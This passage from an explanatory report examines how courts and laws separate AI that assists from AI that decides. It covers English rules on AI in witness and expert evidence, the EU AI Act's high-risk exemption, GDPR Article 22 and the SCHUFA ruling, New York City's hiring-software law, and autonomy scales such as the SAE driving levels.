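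Unlike STM, the council clearly classed rephrasing as substantive, but it was less consistent about grammar. Its definition treats correcting grammar, such as changing a witness's "we was stopped" to "we were stopped", as administrative. But in discussing the stricter rules, it wrote that using AI to improve a statement's grammar would appear to go beyond what they permit. For trials in other courts, it named transcription as the only exception. A solicitor could therefore use the report to justify either making the correction or leaving the witness's wording unchanged.

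The council also mentioned a suggestion that even using AI to transcribe a witness might breach Practice Direction 57AC. It pointed out that no general rule requires a lawyer to check an automatic transcript.

The proposal would have treated software more strictly than lawyers, who may draft an entire statement from their notes. The council acknowledged that a lawyer might improve a witness's phrasing without AI. Lawyers have professional duties and can explain an edit afterwards, which is one defence of the difference, but the same is true of a lawyer who uses AI to rephrase a sentence, compares it with the notes and signs the certificate. The stronger argument for the ban is that software can rewrite every sentence in seconds, and a busy lawyer is unlikely to check each change as carefully as one they made themselves.

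### From generating to influencing

The proposals drew early criticism for their wording. In Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*, an expert said that the consultation should produce sensible limits but that precision was needed.

The consultation closed in April, and the working group published an update in July. Respondents broadly agreed that existing professional duties were enough for lawyers' own documents, but disagreed about witness statements. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quoted the group's summary of one concern, that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that are not immediately apparent. The group added that many such concerns did not originate with AI and came under existing principles for preparing and testing evidence. It was still considering whether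 statements of truth and cross-examination were sufficient. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, the group was also exploring whether any form of disclosure would help the courts or only complicate their work.

Cross-examination is good at exposing claims that a witness will not repeat, but it is less effective at recovering doubts that software has removed from the witness's statement, because the opposing lawyer does not know to ask about them. This is the best argument for adding a declaration to the existing checks.

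The group did recommend a declaration in its final report, published at the end of October with 15 recommendations. Under the new test, as described in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), a witness of fact, meaning someone who gives evidence about events rather than expert opinion, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. The group stressed that its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself".

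The table compares the two reports.

| Document | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | A named lawyer takes responsibility; no AI declaration | The same |
| Lists of documents for the other side | No statement about AI | Guidance, depending on a separate review |
| Witness statements | For trial, the lawyer declares that AI was not used to generate content | The witness of fact declares that AI did not generate or influence substantive content |
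| Expert reports | The expert explains all AI use except administrative uses, and names the tools | The expert declares AI that generated or influenced substantive content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |

Most of the October recommendations need action by other bodies. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reported that the council had asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the civil courts' rules, for a risk-based practice direction. The council also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools. In February it had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Carolino (2026) reported in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the council also did not recommend making parties seek permission to use AI.

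The change of signatory in the third row matters because a solicitor may know that the office's interview software transcribes, corrects and shortens in one step, while the witness usually sees only the result and could make a false declaration in good faith. To prevent this, the solicitor would have to tell the witness what the software did or have the witness compare the draft with a recording.

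### One statement under both tests

The example of the motorist from the first section, who was mostly watching the bicycle and not the van's brake lights, can show how the tests differ. In the table, each use of AI is the only one, the statement is for trial, and nobody corrects the result before signing.

| What the AI did | Could the lawyer truthfully make the February declaration? | Could the motorist truthfully make the October declaration? |
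|---|---|---|
| Left out "um" when transcribing | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribed "I didn't see the brake lights" as "I did see the brake lights" | Probably, because the purpose was transcription | No |
| Changed "he" to "the cyclist" while correcting grammar | Unclear | Yes, if the motorist meant the cyclist |
| Changed "maybe 20 metres" to "about 20 metres" | No, because this is rephrasing | Probably |
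| Removed "I was mostly looking at the bike" | No | No |
| Added "The van slowed without warning" | No | No |
| Suggested questions for the solicitor to ask | Yes | Unclear |

Both tests catch the missing explanation and the invented sentence. They differ on the transcription error because the February wording depended on why someone used AI, while the October wording depends on the result. Transcribing "didn't" as "did" reverses the evidence, so the October answer is clearly better. The October test is also more lenient about the harmless change from "maybe" to "about".

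The October test is harder to apply, though, because it requires a comparison with the original account, as other effect-based rules do. Under the February test, the lawyer mostly needed to know which software the office had used and for what. The Civil Justice Council noticed this difficulty in February, when it wrote that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of the interview. Without such a record, the motorist has to rely on memory after reading a draft that may have changed what they remember.

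The October test also serves one of its purposes imperfectly. Legal Futures reported that the working group wanted to ensure witnesses give evidence "in their own words". But if AI turned the motorist's whole paragraph into formal English without changing any fact or doubt, the motorist could arguably still sign the declaration, even though few of the words were theirs. The separate duty to use the witness's own words where practicable would still apply, but the declaration would not reveal the breach. The February declaration covered rephrasing, so it would have revealed it.

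A lawyer might reply that tone and emphasis are part of the substance of evidence, which is plausible when the dispute is over whether a witness is confident or hesitant. But the October test would then forbid most rephrasing, and "maybe" and "about" may no longer be interchangeable.

### How far influence reaches

Lawyers soon objected that the new word was unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported their concern that even routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" evidence. The dispute would then move from the line between editing and drafting to the line between influence and background.

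"Influence" has at least three possible meanings. In the narrowest sense, AI influences a statement only if its output appears in the text, as a changed phrase or an added fact. In a wider sense, AI influences a statement if the content would have been different without it. If AI suggests asking about the brake lights and the motorist then mentions them, the suggestion counts as influence even though the motorist chose every word. The widest sense also includes help that may have affected the witness's memory or confidence, such as a chatbot's explanation of how quickly vans can stop.

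The narrow meaning is the easiest to apply, but it misses real dangers. In one criminal case, a witness's phone held practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers, which the witness said they had prepared with AI. The Court of Appeal said witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing this way, Legal Futures reported. A witness who rehearsed before giving a statement might repeat the suggested answers in their own words, leaving no AI text in it. The wider meanings cover this, but they also cover a solicitor who uses AI to find the emails a witness needs to comment on.

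According to Carolino, the working group clarified that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool. Together with the focus on results, this means that a solicitor does not break the rule merely by opening an AI research program. The clarification does not settle the lawyers' question of how closely a result must be connected to the AI before the witness has to mention it.

Some similar rules qualify how much AI must influence a decision. The EU AI Act's exemption mentions systems that do not "materially" influence a decision, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission in Australia recommended that courts tell people about decisions "made or materially influenced by AI". The English test uses "substantive" to describe the content that AI affects, but sets no threshold for the amount of influence. Adding "materially" would excuse trivial connections, though judges would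 still have to decide which ones are trivial. Worked examples would probably help more. A practice direction could state that using AI to locate documents does not count, but using it to suggest a witness's answers does.

The objection is therefore right about preparation and research, where the February proposal was clearer because it depended only on how the text was produced. The objection is weaker on grammar and transcription, where the February categories conflicted or let errors through, and the October test at least focuses on whether the evidence changed.

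### A different duty for experts

The same wording would apply to experts, but with different consequences. A witness of fact has to declare that there was no AI influence, so one who reads "influenced" broadly may be unable to sign. An expert may use AI but has to disclose its influence on the report, so reading the word broadly leads to too much disclosure, which wastes some of the reader's time but does not keep the report out of evidence.

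A fifth of the 525 expert witnesses who answered a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon had used AI in their expert work. The Civil Justice Council said in February that expert evidence may properly include AI-generated material, provided the expert identifies and explains it. The council doubted that experts should always have to disclose using AI for research or to extract material from large collections of documents. But its February wording exempted only transcription and other administrative uses, so experts would have had to disclose both.

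*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports how Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a leader of the working group, interpreted the October version. Without waiting for new rules, she told experts to disclose AI use that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. This wording is close to the widest of the three meanings and would probably include much of the research that the council had doubted experts needed to disclose.

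Smith expected the declaration to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for the task, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Describing the method is more useful than naming a product. If an expert discloses that AI sorted 4,000 maintenance records and that they checked a random 200, the other side can ask how many were wrong. A disclosure that the expert "used Copilot" doesn't show whether the software corrected punctuation or formed the opinion. Smith was more concerned that experts might hand their opinions over to AI and lose their independent judgement. In one family case, a judge could not give much weight to reports on which a social worker had used Microsoft Copilot.

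Smith also advised experts to discuss their intended use of AI with the instructing solicitors before starting. They can then agree on what records to keep, so the expert will not have to reconstruct months of small uses just before signing.

### Rules for filings in other courts

Courts elsewhere have made different choices about lawyers' documents. In February, the Civil Justice Council described several, including a Texas rule from September 2024 and a Pennsylvania judge's order from May 2025. The table compares them with the English recommendation for a written legal argument.

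| Court | When the duty arises | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (recommended) | Always | Take professional responsibility for the document |
| Singapore | When the court asks | Declare that any AI use complied with the court's guide |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | When AI has helped prepare written submissions | Verify in the submissions that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant |
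| Federal court, Northern District of Texas | When a lawyer uses generative AI to prepare a brief | Disclose this on the first page, and identify the parts if the judge directs |
| Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | When anyone uses generative AI to prepare a filing | Disclose this, identify the generated portions, the tool and how it was used, and certify that every citation has been verified |

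The two American rules depend on whether someone used generative AI to "prepare" a document. Suppose a lawyer writes a brief alone, asks a chatbot to find its weakest argument and then deletes that argument. The lawyer has probably used AI to prepare the brief, so the Texas rule requires a notice on the first page. Under Arteaga's order, the lawyer must also name the chatbot and describe the use. The order also requires lawyers to identify generated content, but this brief has none, because the chatbot only led the lawyer to cut text. The English recommendation requires no disclosure, and neither does the Singapore guide unless the court asks.

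The sentences that create the American duties make no exception for correcting grammar. This avoids arguments over whether a use was administrative, but a literal reading could require notices on a large share of briefs once word processors include generative AI. Judges would then learn little from each notice. Arteaga's order is more useful to judges because they can concentrate on the portions that the lawyer identified. It also means more work for the lawyer, who may have accepted dozens of small suggestions across a long filing.

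Arteaga's order applies equally to people without lawyers. The Civil Justice Council left them out of its inquiry because they have no professional regulator, and because AI may be the only help some of them can get. In October it recommended urgent work on guidance for them. A responsibility-based rule is harder to extend to this group because someone without legal training can sign a document but may not know how to check whether the cases it cites are real.

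The Supreme Court of New South Wales bases its rules on the type of document as well as the use of AI. Lawyers must verify the citations in written submissions, where invented citations are the obvious danger. Affidavits and witness statements must instead include a declaration like the Land and Environment Court's. A lawyer may ask for permission to use AI to prepare an attachment to a witness statement, but only in exceptional cases and after giving detailed information about the proposed use. The duty for submissions is much easier to check than the declaration because the opposing lawyer can look up each citation.

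Singapore's guide lets individual judges decide whether to require a declaration of compliance in a given case. This avoids routine paperwork, but a judge has to suspect something before asking, and fluent AI text gives little reason for suspicion.

### Judges' own use

Guidance for judges separates tasks more explicitly than most of the rules for lawyers. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's summary of updated English guidance, reported that AI may help judges to summarise large bodies of text and perform administrative tasks. The guidance warned them against using it for legal research or analysis. The Civil Justice Council's working group, by contrast, could not agree on lawyers' use of AI for research.

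The division between administrative and substantive use is weakest for summarising. When a judge reads a summary of 300 pages, the software has selected which facts the judge sees. If the summary omits that the motorist was watching the bicycle, the judge may reason carefully and still give the motorist's evidence too much weight. ICML barred its reviewers from requesting AI summaries for a similar reason. A summary is safer for a judge who has already read the evidence and wants help finding a passage again, but both uses fall into the same category.

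The English judiciary has since described its approach in terms of AI's role in a decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits it to using AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides senior judges and officials in choosing, testing and overseeing AI tools, and complements the guidance for individual judges. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice, who chaired the Civil Justice Council's working group, thinks AI could have transformative implications for justice.

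The words "support" and "replace" describe the two ends of a range, from a system that numbers the pages of a file to one that issues judgments by itself. A system that drafts reasons for the judge to approve falls in between. Whether it supports or replaces the judge's decision depends on how often the judge would have reached a different result without the draft, which nobody can tell from a description of the tool.

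The Victorian Law Reform Commission comes closer to testing this by recommending that courts and the state's main tribunal notify people when AI made or materially influenced a decision that significantly affects their rights, and explain clearly how the decision was made. It also recommends a public inventory of the courts' AI tools, updated every year. A losing party could learn from the inventory that the court owned a summarising tool. But they could learn whether the tool had influenced their own case only if the judge had kept a record of using it and had noticed what the summary left out.

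## Statutes and judgments: preparing a decision and making one

Laws on automated decisions impose heavy duties on systems that make decisions about people, but few or none on tools that only prepare, advise or assist. A judge who reads an AI summary still makes the decision, as does a recruiter who reads an AI ranking or a bank employee who looks up a credit score. This distinction resembles the one between substantive and administrative use, but the stakes are higher because someone may be denied a job, a loan or a visa if a tool is misclassified.

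Three laws distinguish between preparing a decision and making one in different ways. Under the EU AI Act, the distinction depends mainly on the task that a system's maker intends it to perform. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. New York City's law on hiring software applies only if an employer gives the software's output enough weight.

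### Four conditions in the AI Act

The AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits, migration and the courts. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must normally meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what can and cannot qualify for this exemption.

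| Condition | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders; marking exact duplicates | Scoring documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
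| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome for the applicant |

The first condition covers software that rearranges information without judging it, such as a program that sorts school applications by grade. The European Commission would also let software flag incomplete forms so that staff can return them. Flagging forms is a procedural task, but an applicant whose form comes back after the deadline may lose a school place or a benefit.

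The second condition applies only after a person has finished the work. The software may then make the result clearer, but it should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Suppose a program shortens a refusal letter and drops the sentence about the right to appeal. That is not an improvement in the Commission's sense, though a journal might call it polishing. However, Article 6(3) concerns what the maker intends the system to do, so an occasional omission like this would not necessarily make the system high-risk.

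The third condition allows AI the most substantive role. Software may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and flag a discrepancy, and a person may change the decision as a result. The Commission wants that person to review both the software's finding and the evidence behind the original assessment. The Act's example is a program that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading.

The fourth condition depends on timing and on how specific the output is. A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can happen during it. General background information can qualify, but the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" in the decision. This is an assumption about how people behave. Some officials may ignore most recommendations, while others may rely so heavily on a search tool that they never consider a provision missing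 from its results.

Under the Commission's draft, the four conditions are the whole test, and there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. But companies should interpret each condition narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. A company therefore cannot safely rely on the name of a task alone, and also has to predict what effect the output will have.

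### The exception for profiling

A system on the Act's list loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without making a prediction or judgement about them. Software that scores job applicants on their likely performance profiles them, so it remains high-risk even if the employer rarely looks at the score.

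This exception to the exemption depends on the kind of help the AI gives, and it is easier to apply than a test of influence. It will sometimes burden a tool that has little effect on the decision, but it prevents a company from arguing that its scores only help someone else decide.

The exception also narrows the third condition. The Commission's draft would exempt software that checks past benefit decisions for inconsistencies, provided it does not evaluate staff performance. It would not exempt software that looks for deviations in hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. A report that one official refuses twice as many claims as their colleagues is hard to classify, because it describes a pattern in decisions but also bears on that official's performance.

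### Who applies the label

The company that supplies a system decides, before anyone uses it, whether the exemption applies. Under the draft guidelines, the company must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The assessment depends on the system's intended purpose, as the company describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission tries to stop companies from choosing a convenient description. Companies that market a general-purpose system for almost any use cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by excluding sensitive uses in the terms of service. They also cannot avoid it by requiring human involvement, which would be a weak safeguard if people approved results routinely.

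The draft also addresses systems made of several parts. Suppose an AI agent files a benefits claim, finds the relevant law, summarises the evidence and drafts a recommendation. On their own, some of these steps might qualify for an exemption, but the Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influenced the decision.

Changes in how customers use a system are harder to deal with. A benefits office might buy a search tool that lists relevant legal provisions, and busy staff might gradually start treating the first result as the answer. The tool would then influence decisions even though its description had not changed. A customer that changes a system's intended purpose can take on the supplier's duties, but when staff habits change gradually, there is no obvious moment to reassess the label.

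Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, makes a similar distinction for courts by excluding systems for "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and other documents. The European Commission adds chatbots that explain court procedures to visitors and software that helps courts draft press releases and legal summaries for the public.

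Whether the tasks in these examples affect a case depends on who uses the output and when. A program that summarises a judgment for the public cannot affect that judgment, but the same program could affect the outcome if it summarised the evidence for the judge before the decision. Anonymisation can also affect a decision if it is done beforehand, for example by hiding that two witnesses have the same surname. The recital's condition about individual cases should catch such uses, but a court that looked only at the word "anonymisation" would miss them.

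The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

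The high-risk requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until then, the exemption can be studied mainly through its wording and the Commission's examples, because companies do not yet have to meet the requirements it would lift.

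### When a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For decisions that rely on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

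The word "solely" gives companies a reason to divide the work. One company can produce a score automatically while another makes the formal decision. The first can then say that it made no decision, and the second can say that it considered the score alongside other information.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the first of these arguments after a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ. She asked what data the agency held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

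In December 2023, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The court reached this result in three steps:

1. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA produced the probability automatically by profiling the person.
3. The score significantly affected that person, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

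The CJEU also considered what would happen if it treated the score as merely preparatory. The credit agency would not have to explain its method, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal but would generally lack the information to do so, and the applicant could be refused a loan without learning how the score was calculated.

Like the Civil Justice Council's later test for witness statements, this reasoning depends on what the output changed. But the CJEU did not measure how much the scores changed lending decisions. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did, as a commentary in the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out.

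A high refusal rate alone would not show reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If it would have accepted most of them without seeing the scores, the scores determined those outcomes. But if it would have refused 930 of the 950 anyway because of their incomes and debts, the scores changed only 20 outcomes. To tell which happened, someone would need to compare similar applicants with different scores, or have staff assess the same applications without the scores.

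The judgment also makes a credit agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. One bank may follow a score almost automatically, while another uses it only to choose which applications to read first. The agency makes the same calculation for both and might not know how each bank uses it, but under the CJEU's reasoning the calculation may count as a decision for the first bank and only as advice for the second.

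The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The CJEU had noted that court's doubts about the relevant German provision, which regulates the use of a score but not its production.

The CJEU developed the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

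The United Kingdom has changed the test. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling led to the decision, so reliance on profiling, which mattered in SCHUFA, is now relevant under the statute.

### How New York City defines assistance

Local Law 144 (New York City, 2021) regulates hiring and promotion software and has been enforced since July 2023. It covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and are used by employers to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law exempts tools such as spreadsheets and junk email filters if they neither support these decisions nor materially affect people.

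The city then defined "substantially assist or replace" in its rules, which appear in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. A tool is covered if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other factor
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

An early screening tool can be covered even if a person makes the final hiring decision. The rules exclude the output of software that only translates or transcribes.

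The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit group, criticised a draft of this definition in its *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022). CDT warned that a tool with 40 per cent of the weight might escape the law while one with 15 per cent was covered. Employers could also avoid the law by giving several automated tools equal weight. The final rules kept the comparison with other factors, which these hypothetical hiring processes illustrate.

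| How the employer weighs candidates | Is an AI tool covered? |
|---|---|
| AI score 40%, interview 40%, references 20% | No, because the interview has equal weight |
| AI score 15%, seven other factors about 12% each | Yes |
| Three AI scores, one-third each | No, on a literal reading |

Even an accurate list of weights may not show which factor determines the result. Suppose an employer ranks candidates on a total that is 40 per cent AI score and 60 per cent interview mark. The AI scores vary widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, but the interview marks are mostly similar, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation of the AI part of the total is therefore 8 points (0.4 × 20), and that of the interview part is 3 (0.6 × 5). If the two scores are unrelated, the AI score accounts for 8²/(8² + 3²), or about 88 per cent, of the variance in the totals.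 It largely determines who comes top, but the city's rules may not cover it because the interview has more weight.

The next table shows how all three laws apply to software that scores job applicants from their CVs. The AI Act column includes the Act's postponed requirements as if they already applied.

| How the employer uses the score | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
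| As one minor factor | High-risk | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Staff reject almost everyone with a low score | High-risk | Possibly covered | Covered if the score has the most weight |
| The software rejects low scorers itself | High-risk | Covered | Covered |

The software is the same in each row. The AI Act treats it as high-risk in every row because it profiles applicants, while whether the other two laws apply depends on what the employer does with the score. It is least clear whether Article 22 applies in the middle row, because SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside company and a court would have to consider how much the employer's own staff contributed.

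### What missing audits can prove

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites for audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the material and contacting employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

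These rates, about 5 and 3 per cent, are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have concluded that the law did not cover its software. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. Some employers might have completed an audit but kept it private, or posted it where the students could not find it. An employer can also lawfully send candidates the notice by email or post. The students would not have received one because they did not apply for jobs.

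Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider sees no audit but cannot tell whether the law required one. The compliance rate for audits cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If all 18 employers that posted audits used one, the rate would be 75 per cent if 24 employers were covered in total and 7.5 per cent if 240 were. Some of the 18 might have posted audits without having to, which would make the rate lower. One employer published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

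Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They could have been right, but an outsider could not check this without knowing how their recruiters used the software. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

The published audits are also weak evidence about hiring software in general. They contain 386 impact ratios, which compare a group's selection or scoring rate with that of the highest-rated group. If an employer selects 40 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.8. Only nine of the ratios were below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination in the United States. But in a companion study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 does not ban tools with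 low ratios, but publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer under other laws.

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the resulting December 2025 report. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department.

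This is good evidence that the city enforced the law poorly, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided they were exempt. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 problems, which the Comptroller described as potential violations, concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence.

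The city department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it declined to create a process for finding potential violations before anyone complains. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them or how much weight the score had.

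The department did agree to use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. A demonstration can show that a program produces a ranking, but not whether recruiters read past the first ten names. To find that out, investigators would need the rankings, the recruiters' decisions and a record of which applications the recruiters opened. The published audit summaries do not have to include any of this.

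## Conceptual work: scales that rank machines by autonomy

Laws on automated decisions mostly sort systems into those that decide and those that help someone decide. Engineers have long used finer divisions. An autonomy scale ranks machines by how far they act without human involvement, and each rank is an autonomy level. If such a scale worked, a rule could require more oversight at each higher level, and nobody would have to argue about whether a program had assisted a decision or made it. Most of the work on these scales consists of definitions and arguments, so testing it means applying the definitions to particular machines and looking for contradictions.

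### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered how much of the work of operating remotely controlled underwater vehicles to give to a computer. Later researchers usually reproduce the scale in a condensed form.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
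| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

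The original table was three pages long and set out the person's tasks beside the computer's, with arrows between them. It also covered only "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Other researchers went on to apply the ten levels to whole systems and to teams of people and machines. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously they had taken the levels.

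Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels are in the right order. Software that filters options may have more power than the person who chooses among them if that person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though offering options seems to involve less autonomy than choosing one. A program that narrows 500 applicants to ten and lets a recruiter pick freely among them is at level 3, although it has already rejected 490 people.

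A scale can give each part of the work its own level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and manual in another. *Algorithms in the court* applies a similar division to judges' work, in a survey about how fair people consider automation at each stage of a judgment. At the highest level of the first stage, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises the information without showing any of it to the judge.

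Four levels describe a system better than one, but they often make it impossible to say which of two systems is more autonomous. Suppose an assessor gives two office tools these levels out of ten:

| Function | Research tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9 | 2 |
| Analysing it | 8 | 2 |
| Selecting an action | 2 | 7 |
| Carrying it out | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The two tools have the same average, although the research tool's most likely failure is misleading someone and the payment tool's is sending money to the wrong account. If carrying out actions counts double, the payment tool ranks higher, by 5.8 to 4.2. If acquiring information counts double instead, the research tool ranks higher, by 5.8 to 4.4. The order is independent of the weights only when one tool is at least as high as the other on every function. If the levels were random and independent, with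 no ties, that would happen for one pair of tools in eight (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The share may be higher in practice, because a tool that is more automated in one function may well be more automated in others.

### Who has to watch the road

The driving scale avoids this problem by ranking only one task. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and the most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3.

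| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat, when the system asks |
| 4 and 5 | The system | The system |

A level 2 system can steer and control the car's speed, but it may not react when something falls off the lorry ahead. The driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over without warning. At level 3, the driver may do other things until the system asks them to take over. The system has to handle emergencies that leave no time for a handover.

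Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the scale, explained its boundaries in an interview, SAE International's *sae revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A car that can pull onto the shoulder by itself when something fails is still at level 3 if it cannot guarantee a safe stop, for example on a bridge with no shoulder. Wendling also rejected "Level 2-Plus", a term suppliers use for advanced level 2 systems, because a person either has to watch the road or does not. A system that drives by itself but sometimes makes mistakes is still at level 2.

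The level applies to the feature in use at the time. On one trip, a car might use a level 2 feature in town, a level 3 feature on the motorway and a level 4 feature to park itself. The scale also leaves out automatic emergency braking, which can act without any human involvement, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. It therefore ranks designs by how they divide the continuing job of driving between person and machine, and a machine that acts alone may not be ranked at all.

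### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies and found them unhelpful for designing unmanned vehicles.

One reason was that a vehicle can be at several levels at once. A drone may follow its route automatically while one person steers its camera and another decides where to send it next. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of a mission and landing, so a single level for the whole mission would be wrong for most of it.

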